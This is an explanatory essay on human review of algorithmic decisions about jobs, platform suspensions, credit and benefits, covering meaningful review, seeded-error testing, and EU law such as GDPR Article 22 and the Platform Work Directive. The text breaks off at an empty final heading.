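# Human oversight of AI decisions that affect people's livelihoods, and what can protect people when no one can check each decision

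## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop when a livelihood is at stake?

Human oversight of AI decisions means the arrangements by which people watch, correct or stop software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about other people. A livelihood is at stake when such a decision gives, changes or ends someone's income. Employers use software to sort job applications and rate staff, delivery platforms to suspend accounts, lenders to refuse credit, and benefit agencies to judge who qualifies. An organisation that wants to reassure people about such a system usually points to a "human in the loop", a person somewhere in the process who can correct a mistake. Lawmakers also rely on this idea. California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 forbids employers to rely solely on software when they fire or discipline someone, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*.

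The phrase "human in the loop" has more than one origin, which is part of the problem with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists three: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a consequential action; and machine learning, where people's feedback helps to train a model. A recruiter who glances down a ranked list of applicants fits none of these very well. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level", is too vague to mean much, and that the phrase is now used mainly to make systems look good. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the outcome and whether anyone has evidence of that effect.

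### Deciding and recommending

An automated decision is one that software makes and puts into effect without a person judging the case. In decision support, software scores or recommends while a person formally decides. A program that rejects every applicant without a driving licence makes automated decisions, while one that ranks the remaining applicants for a recruiter provides decision support. Neither requires AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, covers both systems that run on fixed rules and those that learn from data.

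In practice, the distinction between the two is hard to maintain. If a person accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it (automation bias), the decision is in effect automated, as the EDPS points out. Its Polish example shows how an organisation can cause this even when the person reviewing the output does nothing wrong. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each would get. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. When an adviser could not depart from the algorithm, the decision was automated, regardless of its official label.

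Algorithmic management is software that does part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring, rating or disciplining. A program may cut a worker's shifts by itself or only advise a supervisor to do so. The decisions include hiring, promotion, shifts, pay, discipline, dismissal and deactivation. Deactivation means suspending or closing a worker's account on a platform, which ends the work. Several of these decisions are on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. According to a summary by FEPS, a Brussels think tank, the list covers recruitment, promotion, termination, the allocation of tasks by personal behaviour or characteristics, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance. Decisions about benefits and credit fall outside employment but are included here because a household that loses a benefit has much the same trouble paying rent as one that loses a wage.

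The list should also include small decisions. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes cancelling shifts based on performance scores among the practices it measured. A cancelled shift cuts an hourly worker's pay, but it may never go through any procedure meant for pay cuts.

### How common the tools are

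The most widely quoted figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Press accounts report that 90% of managers in the United States, 79% in Europe (France, Germany, Italy and Spain) and 40% in Japan work at firms with at least one of 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. These tools range from software that allocates schedules or records working time to software that sanctions poor performance. The definition also includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. The OECD attributes the high totals to the breadth of this definition.

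In the survey, a firm with one rostering program counts the same as a firm that disciplines staff by score. The figure most relevant to livelihoods is for tools that sanction poor performance, which was 14% across all the countries, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. About 90% of firms in the United States used tools for evaluating workers, compared with 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan.

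Workers report much less algorithmic management than firms do. The OECD counts a firm as soon as it has one tool in one department, which helps explain the gap. In *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a study by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, 19% of employees in the EU said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. The Joint Research Centre found a similar share for tasks, 21%, but 24% for automatically allocated schedules. Eurofound asked about working hours rather than rosters or shifts and counted only employees, which may explain some of the difference on schedules.

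These percentages show that software is now part of ordinary management well beyond the platforms. They don't measure how many workers were dismissed or suspended, or how often a person approved the result. Software goes further on the platforms themselves. In a survey used for Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of the online platform workers who took part reported constant time tracking.

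### Four places for a person

To compare the choices, imagine a delivery platform whose system flags 2,000 courier accounts a day for suspension, on suspicion of faked deliveries or shared accounts. Of those couriers, 200 have done nothing wrong and were flagged because, for example, a phone lost its location signal or a customer lied about a missing meal. In real life, nobody would know the figure of 200 so exactly.

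*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the clearest way to sort the roles a platform might give a person. It asks whether the decision can happen without that person. With a human in the loop, no suspension takes effect until someone approves it. With a human on the loop, the system suspends accounts by itself while someone watches and can step in. The paper also discusses an older scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. That scale puts a computer that acts once a person approves just one level below a computer that acts unless a person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that this small step gives the person a different kind of role.

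In a third position, further from the individual case, a person sets the rules in advance, such as how much evidence a suspension requires, and checks the totals each week to see whether the rules work. Baum and Laux count both setting the rules and checking the totals as being on the loop. They compare setting the rules to adjusting the threshold that triggers a car's emergency brakes, because no person could react in time to brake. Someone in this position can improve later decisions but can't step in for a courier who is being suspended today.

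The remaining form of human oversight is the appeal, in which a person reopens a suspended courier's case at the courier's request. It does not fit neatly into Baum and Laux's scheme, because their periodic reviewer corrects the system's future behaviour rather than a decision already made. An appeal may be the only contact couriers ever have with a human being.

| Where the person stands | If the person does nothing | What the person can change |
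|---|---|---|
| Approving before effect (in the loop) | The courier keeps working | This courier's case |
| Watching and stepping in (on the loop) | The suspension takes effect | This courier's case, if there is time |
| Setting rules and reading totals | The system carries on as before | Future cases |
| Reviewing afterwards, on request | The suspension stands | This courier's case, once the loss has begun |

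The middle column matters most to the courier. If staff fall behind at a gate, suspensions queue up and the platform has to wait, whereas at a switch the suspensions go through unchecked and couriers lose work.

Even so, the gate is not always the better safeguard. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve each suspension, but clicks "approve" without judging any of them, is in the loop but oversees nothing. This is called nominal review. They think a well-prepared watcher with real power to intervene may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. That seems right, but the protection depends on the watcher noticing the case in time, and a courier whom the watcher misses is out of work by default.

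### Two kinds of error

The system can harm an innocent courier by flagging them (a false positive) or miss a dishonest one by leaving their account open (a false negative). The 200 innocent couriers are false positives. Nobody knows how many dishonest couriers the system misses, because nobody examines the accounts it doesn't flag.

A reviewer who sees only flagged accounts can therefore clear couriers who were wrongly flagged but cannot catch cheats whom the system missed. The reviewer can also add errors by clearing a courier who really did fake deliveries. Accuracy is a poor measure of how much the reviewer helps, because someone who approves all 2,000 suspensions without reading them is right 90% of the time but helps none of the 200 couriers who were wrongly suspended.

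The choice of denominator can also make the system look better. If the platform had 500,000 honest couriers, 200 wrongful flags in one day would affect 0.04% of them, even though one suspension in ten would still be wrong.

Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose the platform requires stronger evidence before flagging a courier, and wrong flags fall from 200 to 60 a day while correct flags fall from 1,800 to 1,140. Each day, 140 more honest couriers keep their accounts, but so do 660 more dishonest ones, or about 4.7 for each honest courier spared. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to suspend an honest courier than to leave a dishonest one working. If it is five times worse, the stricter rule is better; if it is only four times worse, the old rule is better. Data about the system can't determine that ratio. Someone has to choose it, often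 the platform, which doesn't lose the income when an honest courier is suspended.

In other kinds of decisions too, different mistakes hurt different people. A wrongful demand for repayment falls on one household, while the loss from an undetected overpayment is spread across all taxpayers. A lender loses money on a bad loan but hardly notices when it turns away a good customer. In hiring, wrongful rejections also leave almost no trace, because the employer never sees how the rejected applicant would have done the job and the applicant seldom learns why they were rejected.

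### Three purposes of review

Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles for the human, including corrective, justificatory, dignitary, accountability and friction roles. They want policymakers to choose among these roles and regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine, rather than carelessly add a person to it. For decisions about livelihoods, the most important purposes are to reduce errors, to make someone answerable for the decision, and to give those affected a hearing by a person.

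Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is a warning against the common assumption that one reviewer will deliver all three. The system compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Wrong notices went out even though managers could point to people responsible for checking them. Wilson and colleagues quote the scholar Ben Green on a similar point: a policy of human oversight can let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and then escape the blame for it.

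In the OECD's survey, 28% of managers who use these tools reported concern that accountability is unclear when a decision is wrong. They raised this concern more often than any other.

A company can also reduce errors without providing either of the other two. If the delivery platform's engineers fixed the fault in its location data, they might clear 100 of the 200 innocent couriers overnight, probably more than a tired reviewer would. But no courier would have spoken to anyone, and the other 100 would still have no one to hold to account.

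A hearing has some value even when the system is right. A courier who did share an account may want to explain that a brother covered two shifts during an illness, and may reasonably expect a person to listen before the income stops. But if the support agent who listens cannot reopen the account, the courier stays suspended even after the hearing.

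## What makes a human review meaningful, and how can that be tested?

An agent who listens to a suspended courier but cannot reopen the account does not offer a meaningful review. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. The ICO released a draft of its broader guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, for consultation in March 2026. In 2019, the ICO already expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely.

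*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of what a reviewer needs to reduce risk, which Sterz and colleagues assume is the main purpose of oversight. The reviewer needs an action that would avert the harm (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise the harm and choose that action (epistemic access), enough discipline to carry it out (self-control), and the wish to do so (fitting intentions). Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together also make someone morally responsible. If they are right, an agency that keeps the facts of a case from a clerk cannot fairly blame the clerk for the wrong decision.

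The EDPS adopts much the same four conditions. They are rather abstract, and someone setting up a review desk for couriers would probably find six practical ones easier to check: power, competence, information, time, freedom from penalty, and intention.

### Six conditions

The other conditions hardly matter if the reviewer can't change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an office where nobody acts on what the reviewer decides. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exam regulator that used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise British school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it gave the group no power over how the algorithm was applied.

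Lack of power may also affect how reviewers see their job. In an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These perceptions don't prove that powerless reviewers work less carefully, but a reviewer who feels that way has little reason to examine a file closely.

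Competence includes knowing the work that the decision is about. A reviewer who has never delivered food may not know that phones lose their location signal in underground car parks, and may mistake the gap for fraud. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it overlaps with the other conditions, since a competent person knows what to do and can do it. According to the EDPS, police and judges in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and some reportedly followed the scores without question. The EDPS recommends that training include real failures of the system, because research suggests that people who have seen it fail are less prone to automation bias.

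Training alone won't remove that bias, because the way work is organised also contributes to it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the EU's rules require the company that provides the system to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the employer that uses the system controls several of the causes.

A competent reviewer who sees only a risk score has nothing to judge it against. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the problem into three questions: whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer can notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. For a courier, the information might include the raw location record, the restaurant's pickup time, the customer's earlier complaints and the courier's own account. Even if a platform stores all of this, the reviewer could miss it if they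 have to open four programs to find it.

An explanation from the system is a poor substitute for such evidence. The explanation may be that the system flagged the courier because the location signal disappeared for 22 minutes, which can also happen to an innocent courier. Explanations can even make reviewers less accurate. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

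The time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to find out. Reading a flag takes seconds, while phoning the restaurant takes minutes. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure mainly reduces what the reviewer can know, but can also take away their power if the chance to override passes before they can act.

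Some reviewers have the time and the evidence but fear the consequences of disagreeing. In Poland's employment services, for example, managers discouraged advisers from changing a category. The ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A penalty can be as mild as extra paperwork. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt that they can justify changing it. A platform imposes this penalty if it lets reviewers approve a suspension with one click but requires a written report to lift one. It could instead ask for a short reason in both cases.

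A reviewer also risks more by overturning a suspension than by approving it. If she reinstates a courier who then fakes another delivery, her name is on the decision. But if she approves a wrongful suspension, the courier's complaint probably goes to another department, and she may never hear of it.

Finally, the reviewer has to intend to judge the case. The EDPS thinks that Robodebt's staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong debt notices, but that management's targets gave them a different goal. It also reports Joint Research Centre experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers can neglect fairness without any ill will. Sterz and colleagues describe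 a manager who has to invite the best candidates for interview and also correct the software's unfairness. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting candidates who look weaker.

Adding a second overseer does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, presumably because each could assume the other was checking.

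Strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another. A review by an expert with an hour per case has no effect if nobody carries out her decision. Most of the conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. Organisations seem to reach very different answers in practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

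An employer could provide all of these conditions and still have reviewers who miss most of the errors, so it is also necessary to measure whether the reviewers find them.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure for organisations to produce. A very low rate looks suspicious, but it doesn't show whether reviewers are exercising their own judgement. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably questions whether the officers were really judging for themselves, but attentive officers would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. The ICO took a more careful position in 2019. It wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely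 agree with the system and also cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

A high override rate is no more reassuring, because a reviewer could reach it by lifting flags at random. Take the delivery platform again, with its 2,000 flags a day, of which 200 are wrong. Suppose a reviewer, or a team of them, lifts 60% of the wrong flags and 5% of the 1,800 right ones. That makes 120 corrections and 90 new errors, for 210 overrides, or 10.5% of all flags. Someone who lifted 210 flags at random would have the same override rate but would correct only about 21 errors, since one flag in ten is wrong.

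| Reviewer | Suspensions lifted | Override rate | Innocent couriers cleared (of 200) | Dishonest couriers cleared (of 1,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts at random | 210 | 10.5% | 21 | 189 |
| Judges the cases | 210 | 10.5% | 120 | 90 |
| Judges equally well, but lifts more readily | 474 | 23.7% | 166 | 308 |

The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, is 60% for the reviewer who judges and 10.5% for the one who guesses. But a reviewer could also reach 100% by lifting every suspension. The last row of the table shows a less extreme case, in which the detection rate rises to 83% although the reviewer has become no better at telling honest couriers from dishonest ones.

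Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also use to describe monitoring, separates the reviewer's skill from their readiness to object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to overseers that are themselves language models. Its findings therefore don't carry over to people, but the two measures do. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how different wrong and right outputs look to the overseer. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a mistake the overseer requires before rejecting an output. If H is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer lifts and F the share of right flags that the reviewer lifts, then

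d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The reviewer who judges the cases has a d′ of about 1.9 (0.25 + 1.64), while the one who lifts at random has a d′ of zero. The reviewer in the last row also has a d′ of 1.9 but a lower c.

The right fix depends on whether d′ or c is the problem. If d′ is low, the reviewers need better evidence, more training or more time. If d′ is good but c is high, they can see the errors but are reluctant to act on them, perhaps because overriding has bad consequences for them. Moving from the third row of the table to the fourth spares 46 more innocent couriers and returns 218 more dishonest ones to work, nearly five for each innocent courier spared. The choice again depends on how the platform weighs the two errors.

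The override rate is still useful as an upper limit on how many errors reviewers caught. If an independent audit shows that 10% of flags are wrong and reviewers lift only 1% of all flags, they have caught at most a tenth of the wrong ones.

### A test with seeded errors

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and nobody knows this in ordinary operation. An organisation can solve this problem with seeded errors, which are cases it already knows to be wrong and places among real ones to see whether reviewers notice. Security screening has a well-established version called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then shows screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends it chiefly as a way to keep people alert, but the results can also be used to measure how many threats they miss.

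The delivery platform could start with 100 past suspensions that it later found were wrong, for instance because a network operator confirmed an outage. Staff who don't review cases would remove the outcome, change the names and dates, and add five of these cases to the queue a day for 20 working days. They would also add 100 suspensions that the platform has confirmed were right, since otherwise a reviewer who lifted every suspension would get a perfect score. The software must treat all 200 as test cases, so that approving one doesn't suspend a real courier.

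Spreading the test cases over many days is better than running them all in one. Adding 100 errors to one day's queue of 2,000 flags would raise the share of wrong flags from 10% to about 14%, which might make reviewers more suspicious than usual. Adding five a day would barely change that share.

Suppose the reviewers find 60 of the 100 seeded errors. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 69%, so the review probably saves between 100 and 138 of the 200 innocent couriers flagged each day. If the reviewers also lift five of the 100 correct suspensions, the interval for that rate is about 2 to 11%. For 1,800 correct flags, that would put about 40 to 200 dishonest couriers back at work. To narrow the interval for the detection rate to between 55 and 65%, the platform would need about 400 seeded errors.

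These numbers are enough to judge the review desk as a whole, but hardly enough to judge an individual reviewer. With 20 reviewers, each would see about five seeded errors. A reviewer who found three of five might have a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 88%, so ranking staff on such results would mostly reflect luck.

The choice of seeded errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. The easiest source is past appeals that couriers won, but somebody has already noticed and proved those errors. The test would miss errors that leave no trace or that affect couriers who find it hard to write an appeal. It would be better to seed several kinds of error in known proportions, including subtle ones, and report the detection rate for each kind.

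Seeding works only for decisions that have a known right answer. The platform can establish whether a delivery took place, and a benefit agency can establish whether it counted the same income twice. An employer can seed an application in which the software has failed to read a qualification, but nobody can say with the same certainty which of two qualified applicants should have got the interview. The EDPS says that reviewers need agreed criteria for such decisions. An employer could also have two people judge the same applications without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, at least one of them must often be wrong by the employer's criteria, but if they agree, they may share a prejudice.

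Other records can fill in what the seeded cases leave out:

- **Time per case.** A median of four seconds all but rules out that anyone read the evidence. A median of four minutes is weaker evidence in the other direction, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.
- **Reasons.** A useful reason mentions a fact that is not in the system's output, such as the restaurant's account of the pickup. If most reasons repeat the flag's own wording, the reviewers probably relied on the flag.
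- **Later reversals.** Suspensions that a reviewer approved and an appeal then overturned are real errors rather than planted ones, but they greatly understate the total. The reviewer who judges the cases approves 1,790 suspensions, 80 of them wrong. If only a quarter of those 80 couriers appeal, and all of them win, the reversal rate is 1.1%, although the reviewer missed 40% of the innocent couriers.

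Reviewers may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Sterz and colleagues expect that reviewers who feel accountable may pay more attention but may also feel more stress. In a test, they might read more slowly than they could on an ordinary day, or overturn any doubtful decision because a missed error will count against them. The result would then reflect the desk's best work rather than the reviews couriers usually get.

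Secrecy is an awkward solution, since staff who discover a hidden test may think management is trying to catch them out. The platform could instead tell reviewers that seeded cases appear throughout the year, without saying when, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. It could then compare real cases from test weeks with those from other weeks. If reviewers spend twice as long on each real case during a test, or lift twice as many suspensions, the detection rate measured in the test is probably higher than the rate in an ordinary week.

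### Reassurance or evidence

Most organisations that advertise a human in the loop publish nothing of this kind. Wilson and colleagues compare humanwashing to greenwashing, in which companies use language to look better for the environment than they are. They think the image of a loop makes humanwashing easier because "in the loop" can mean being kept informed, usually without being expected to act, or being part of a control loop, in which instructions go back to the machine and change what it does. A company can therefore use the same phrase for an employee who only receives notifications and one who can stop a suspension.

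They also see a legal incentive to use the phrase loosely. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, and several data protection rights apply only to decisions made solely by software. So an organisation could gain by claiming a person was involved without saying what that person did.

The criticism of the phrase is persuasive, but it doesn't show that any particular review is worthless, since a platform with an excellent review desk might use the same vague words in its advertising. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to observe the people who are supposedly in the loop and to survey them on matters such as how often they override the system. The observation seems more valuable, because frequencies alone would have the same problem as the override rate.

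A published test result would show what difference the human reviewer makes. For the delivery platform, it would have to include the detection rate, the rate of wrongly lifted suspensions, and the number and kinds of seeded cases. It would also have to state who chose those cases, what the reviewers knew about the test, and how long they spent on each case compared with an ordinary week. Couriers and regulators could then work out that about 80 innocent couriers a day still lose their accounts after human review. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well human oversight performs. It also presents a proposal by Laux that organisations publish the results of such tests and show whether their oversight is genuine or symbolic.

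An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted its AI Act, proposes randomised controlled trials for each high-risk use to find out whether human oversight can work there at all. If people could not prevent a system's biases, the system would be kept out of use in its current form. Such a trial could compare decisions made with and without the review. It could also show effects that a seeded test misses, such as whether developers become careless because they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes. But it would be slower and more expensive than a seeded test, and the result might not hold once the system or the workload changed. Gaube and colleagues caution that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria.

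A seeded test also needs a pass mark. A mark of 60% could be tolerable or far too low, depending largely on whether couriers whose wrongful suspensions the reviewers miss can get their accounts back on appeal the next day or only a month later.

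## When does the law require a person to decide or to review?

Most of the main laws on automated decisions base their rules on whether a person took part in the decision at all, and none sets a minimum standard for how well reviewers must perform. The laws differ in which decisions need a person, whether that person must be involved before or after the decision takes effect, what the person has to do, and whom the law leaves out. Timing may matter most to a suspended courier, who needs income for this month's rent but may have no right to a review until next month.

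### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's preamble include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A dismissal, a closed account or a refused benefit would normally qualify too, but one cancelled shift might not.

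Under the Article's three exceptions, an organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as it may for a benefit agency, that law must contain its own safeguards.

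The exceptions therefore change when a person must be involved. If none applies, a person has to judge the courier's case before the suspension. If the platform can rely on the contract, its software may suspend the courier at once, and the courier has to request human review afterwards. Article 22 doesn't set a deadline for that review or require the platform to keep the account open in the meantime.

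The Article also does not define what the person must do. The EU's data protection authorities have tried to fill this gap with guidance that the person's involvement should be more than a token gesture and that the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision. These are two of the six conditions for a meaningful review, and a reviewer could meet both while having only four seconds per case.

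The word "solely" limits Article 22 much more than the exceptions do. If a person really made the decision and software only advised, the Article gives the courier no protection, however bad the advice was. Most of the important disputes have therefore been about what counts as a decision and how much a person has to contribute to it.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA declined to give her the full calculation and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. If SCHUFA was right, she could not enforce Article 22 against either company, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender could say that an employee had made its decision.

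The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so people don't have to object before it applies to them.

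This makes it harder to avoid the Article by splitting the work between two companies. It also makes the reviewer's diligence less important. A lender's staff may nearly always follow a score because they are careless or because the score is very good. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score could count as a decision in either case, because the Court asked how heavily the lender relied on it, not whether the lender had good reasons to.

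The ruling leaves two things unclear about decisions at work. The Court didn't say how much reliance counts as "strong", and it ruled on a score that one company passes to another. A delivery platform that buys fraud scores from a supplier is fairly close to the SCHUFA case, but one that calculates the scores itself and has its own staff approve suspensions is not, since both steps happen in one company. Couriers on the second kind of platform would probably have to show that the staff contributed nothing of substance.

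Drivers had already made that argument in Amsterdam, where the court of appeal ruled in April 2023 on accounts that Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role in several of them had been much more than symbolic. It therefore treated those closures as automated decisions. In a separate ruling the same day, the court applied Article 22 to software that the ride-hailing company Ola used to score its drivers for fraud.

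The Uber ruling deals more directly with nominal review than SCHUFA does, because a platform can't avoid the ban merely by naming an employee who approved the closure. But applying the ruling depends on evidence the platform holds. A driver can't see how long a reviewer had the file open, what the reviewer read, or how often the reviewer disagrees with the software. These drivers also had to go through two courts to get an answer, which few people who have just lost their income can afford to do without help.

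### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the Article as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

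That last change matters more than the rewording around it. At present, a platform would struggle to argue that automatic suspension is necessary for its contracts with couriers, because it could hire people to decide. Under the Commission's text, it could make that argument even if staff were available, so it could suspend a courier first and offer human review afterwards. Most employers and platforms would want to use this contract exception, because consent is a much weaker basis when someone who needs the work can hardly refuse.

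EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves the Article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, makes the same criticism and warns that automated decisions would become easier. Supporters in business want assurance that they may automate a decision without first proving that a human process would work less well. Their complaint is fair, because the present wording leaves "necessary" undefined, but the Commission's proposal resolves the uncertainty entirely in favour of the organisation that automates the decision.

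In February 2026, the first draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the Commission's change to Article 22, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. EDRi welcomed the apparent removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft in the spring reworded the Article, but apparently with little practical difference from the present rule.

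By June, Article 22 seems to have become less urgent. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724, (EU) 2018/1725* (2026), a note to the member states' ambassadors, lists disputes for them to settle about trade secrets, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, but not about Article 22. The note also records that many delegations had complained about the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights.

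The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Neither Rudl nor White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions a change to Article 22. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's account of the position, describes changes to information duties, breach reports and the use of sensitive data for AI, but none to automated decisions. This suggests that the Council kept roughly to its earlier line, but summaries could easily omit a small change to the wording of Article 22, and even a small change involving the word "necessary" would matter.

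The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared on 24 November. Rudl reported that Parliament expected to do so in February. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that, so the Commission's version could still return. In the meantime, the existing Article 22 applies.

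### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than the GDPR. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The human must do so before the decision takes effect, and the directive has no exception for contracts or consent. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes it as a ban on firing by algorithm.

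Article 10 also requires platforms to have enough people to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work, though it may not protect them from subtler pressure such as extra paperwork. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

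Article 11 adds a review after the decision. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. A worker may then ask for a review and must get a written, properly reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. These rights cover decisions that software "took or supported", so a platform can't remove them by adding a person who approves the software's flags.

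Two weeks is still a long time for a courier to go without pay. If the delivery platform wrongly suspended 80 couriers a day after an initial review, and each waited the full two weeks, about 1,120 would be waiting at any time. The directive's requirement that a human make the original decision therefore protects them more than the later review does, provided that the human really judges the case.

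The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The European Commission estimated that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers in the EU as self-employed, according to Human Rights Watch. The presumption gives such workers access to other labour rights, but the rule on human decisions covers people who perform platform work whether or not they are employees. It doesn't cover anyone who works elsewhere, including a warehouse employee whose manager uses much the same software.

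Most couriers did not yet have these rights in practice in late November 2026. An EU directive requires governments to write its content into national law, and until they do, a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company. The deadline for this directive was 2 December 2026. Human Rights Watch found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted it into national law, while eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. France's labour minister had acknowledged that the country would miss the deadline.

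The Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them, but this is slow. Human Rights Watch cites the €34 million fine Germany received in 2025 for its delay over the EU's whistle-blower directive, more than three years after the deadline. Some governments may also be waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the platform rules, as employers' groups have asked it to. A global treaty on platform work, International Labour Organization Convention No. 193, followed in June 2026, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

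### Oversight of the system instead of the case

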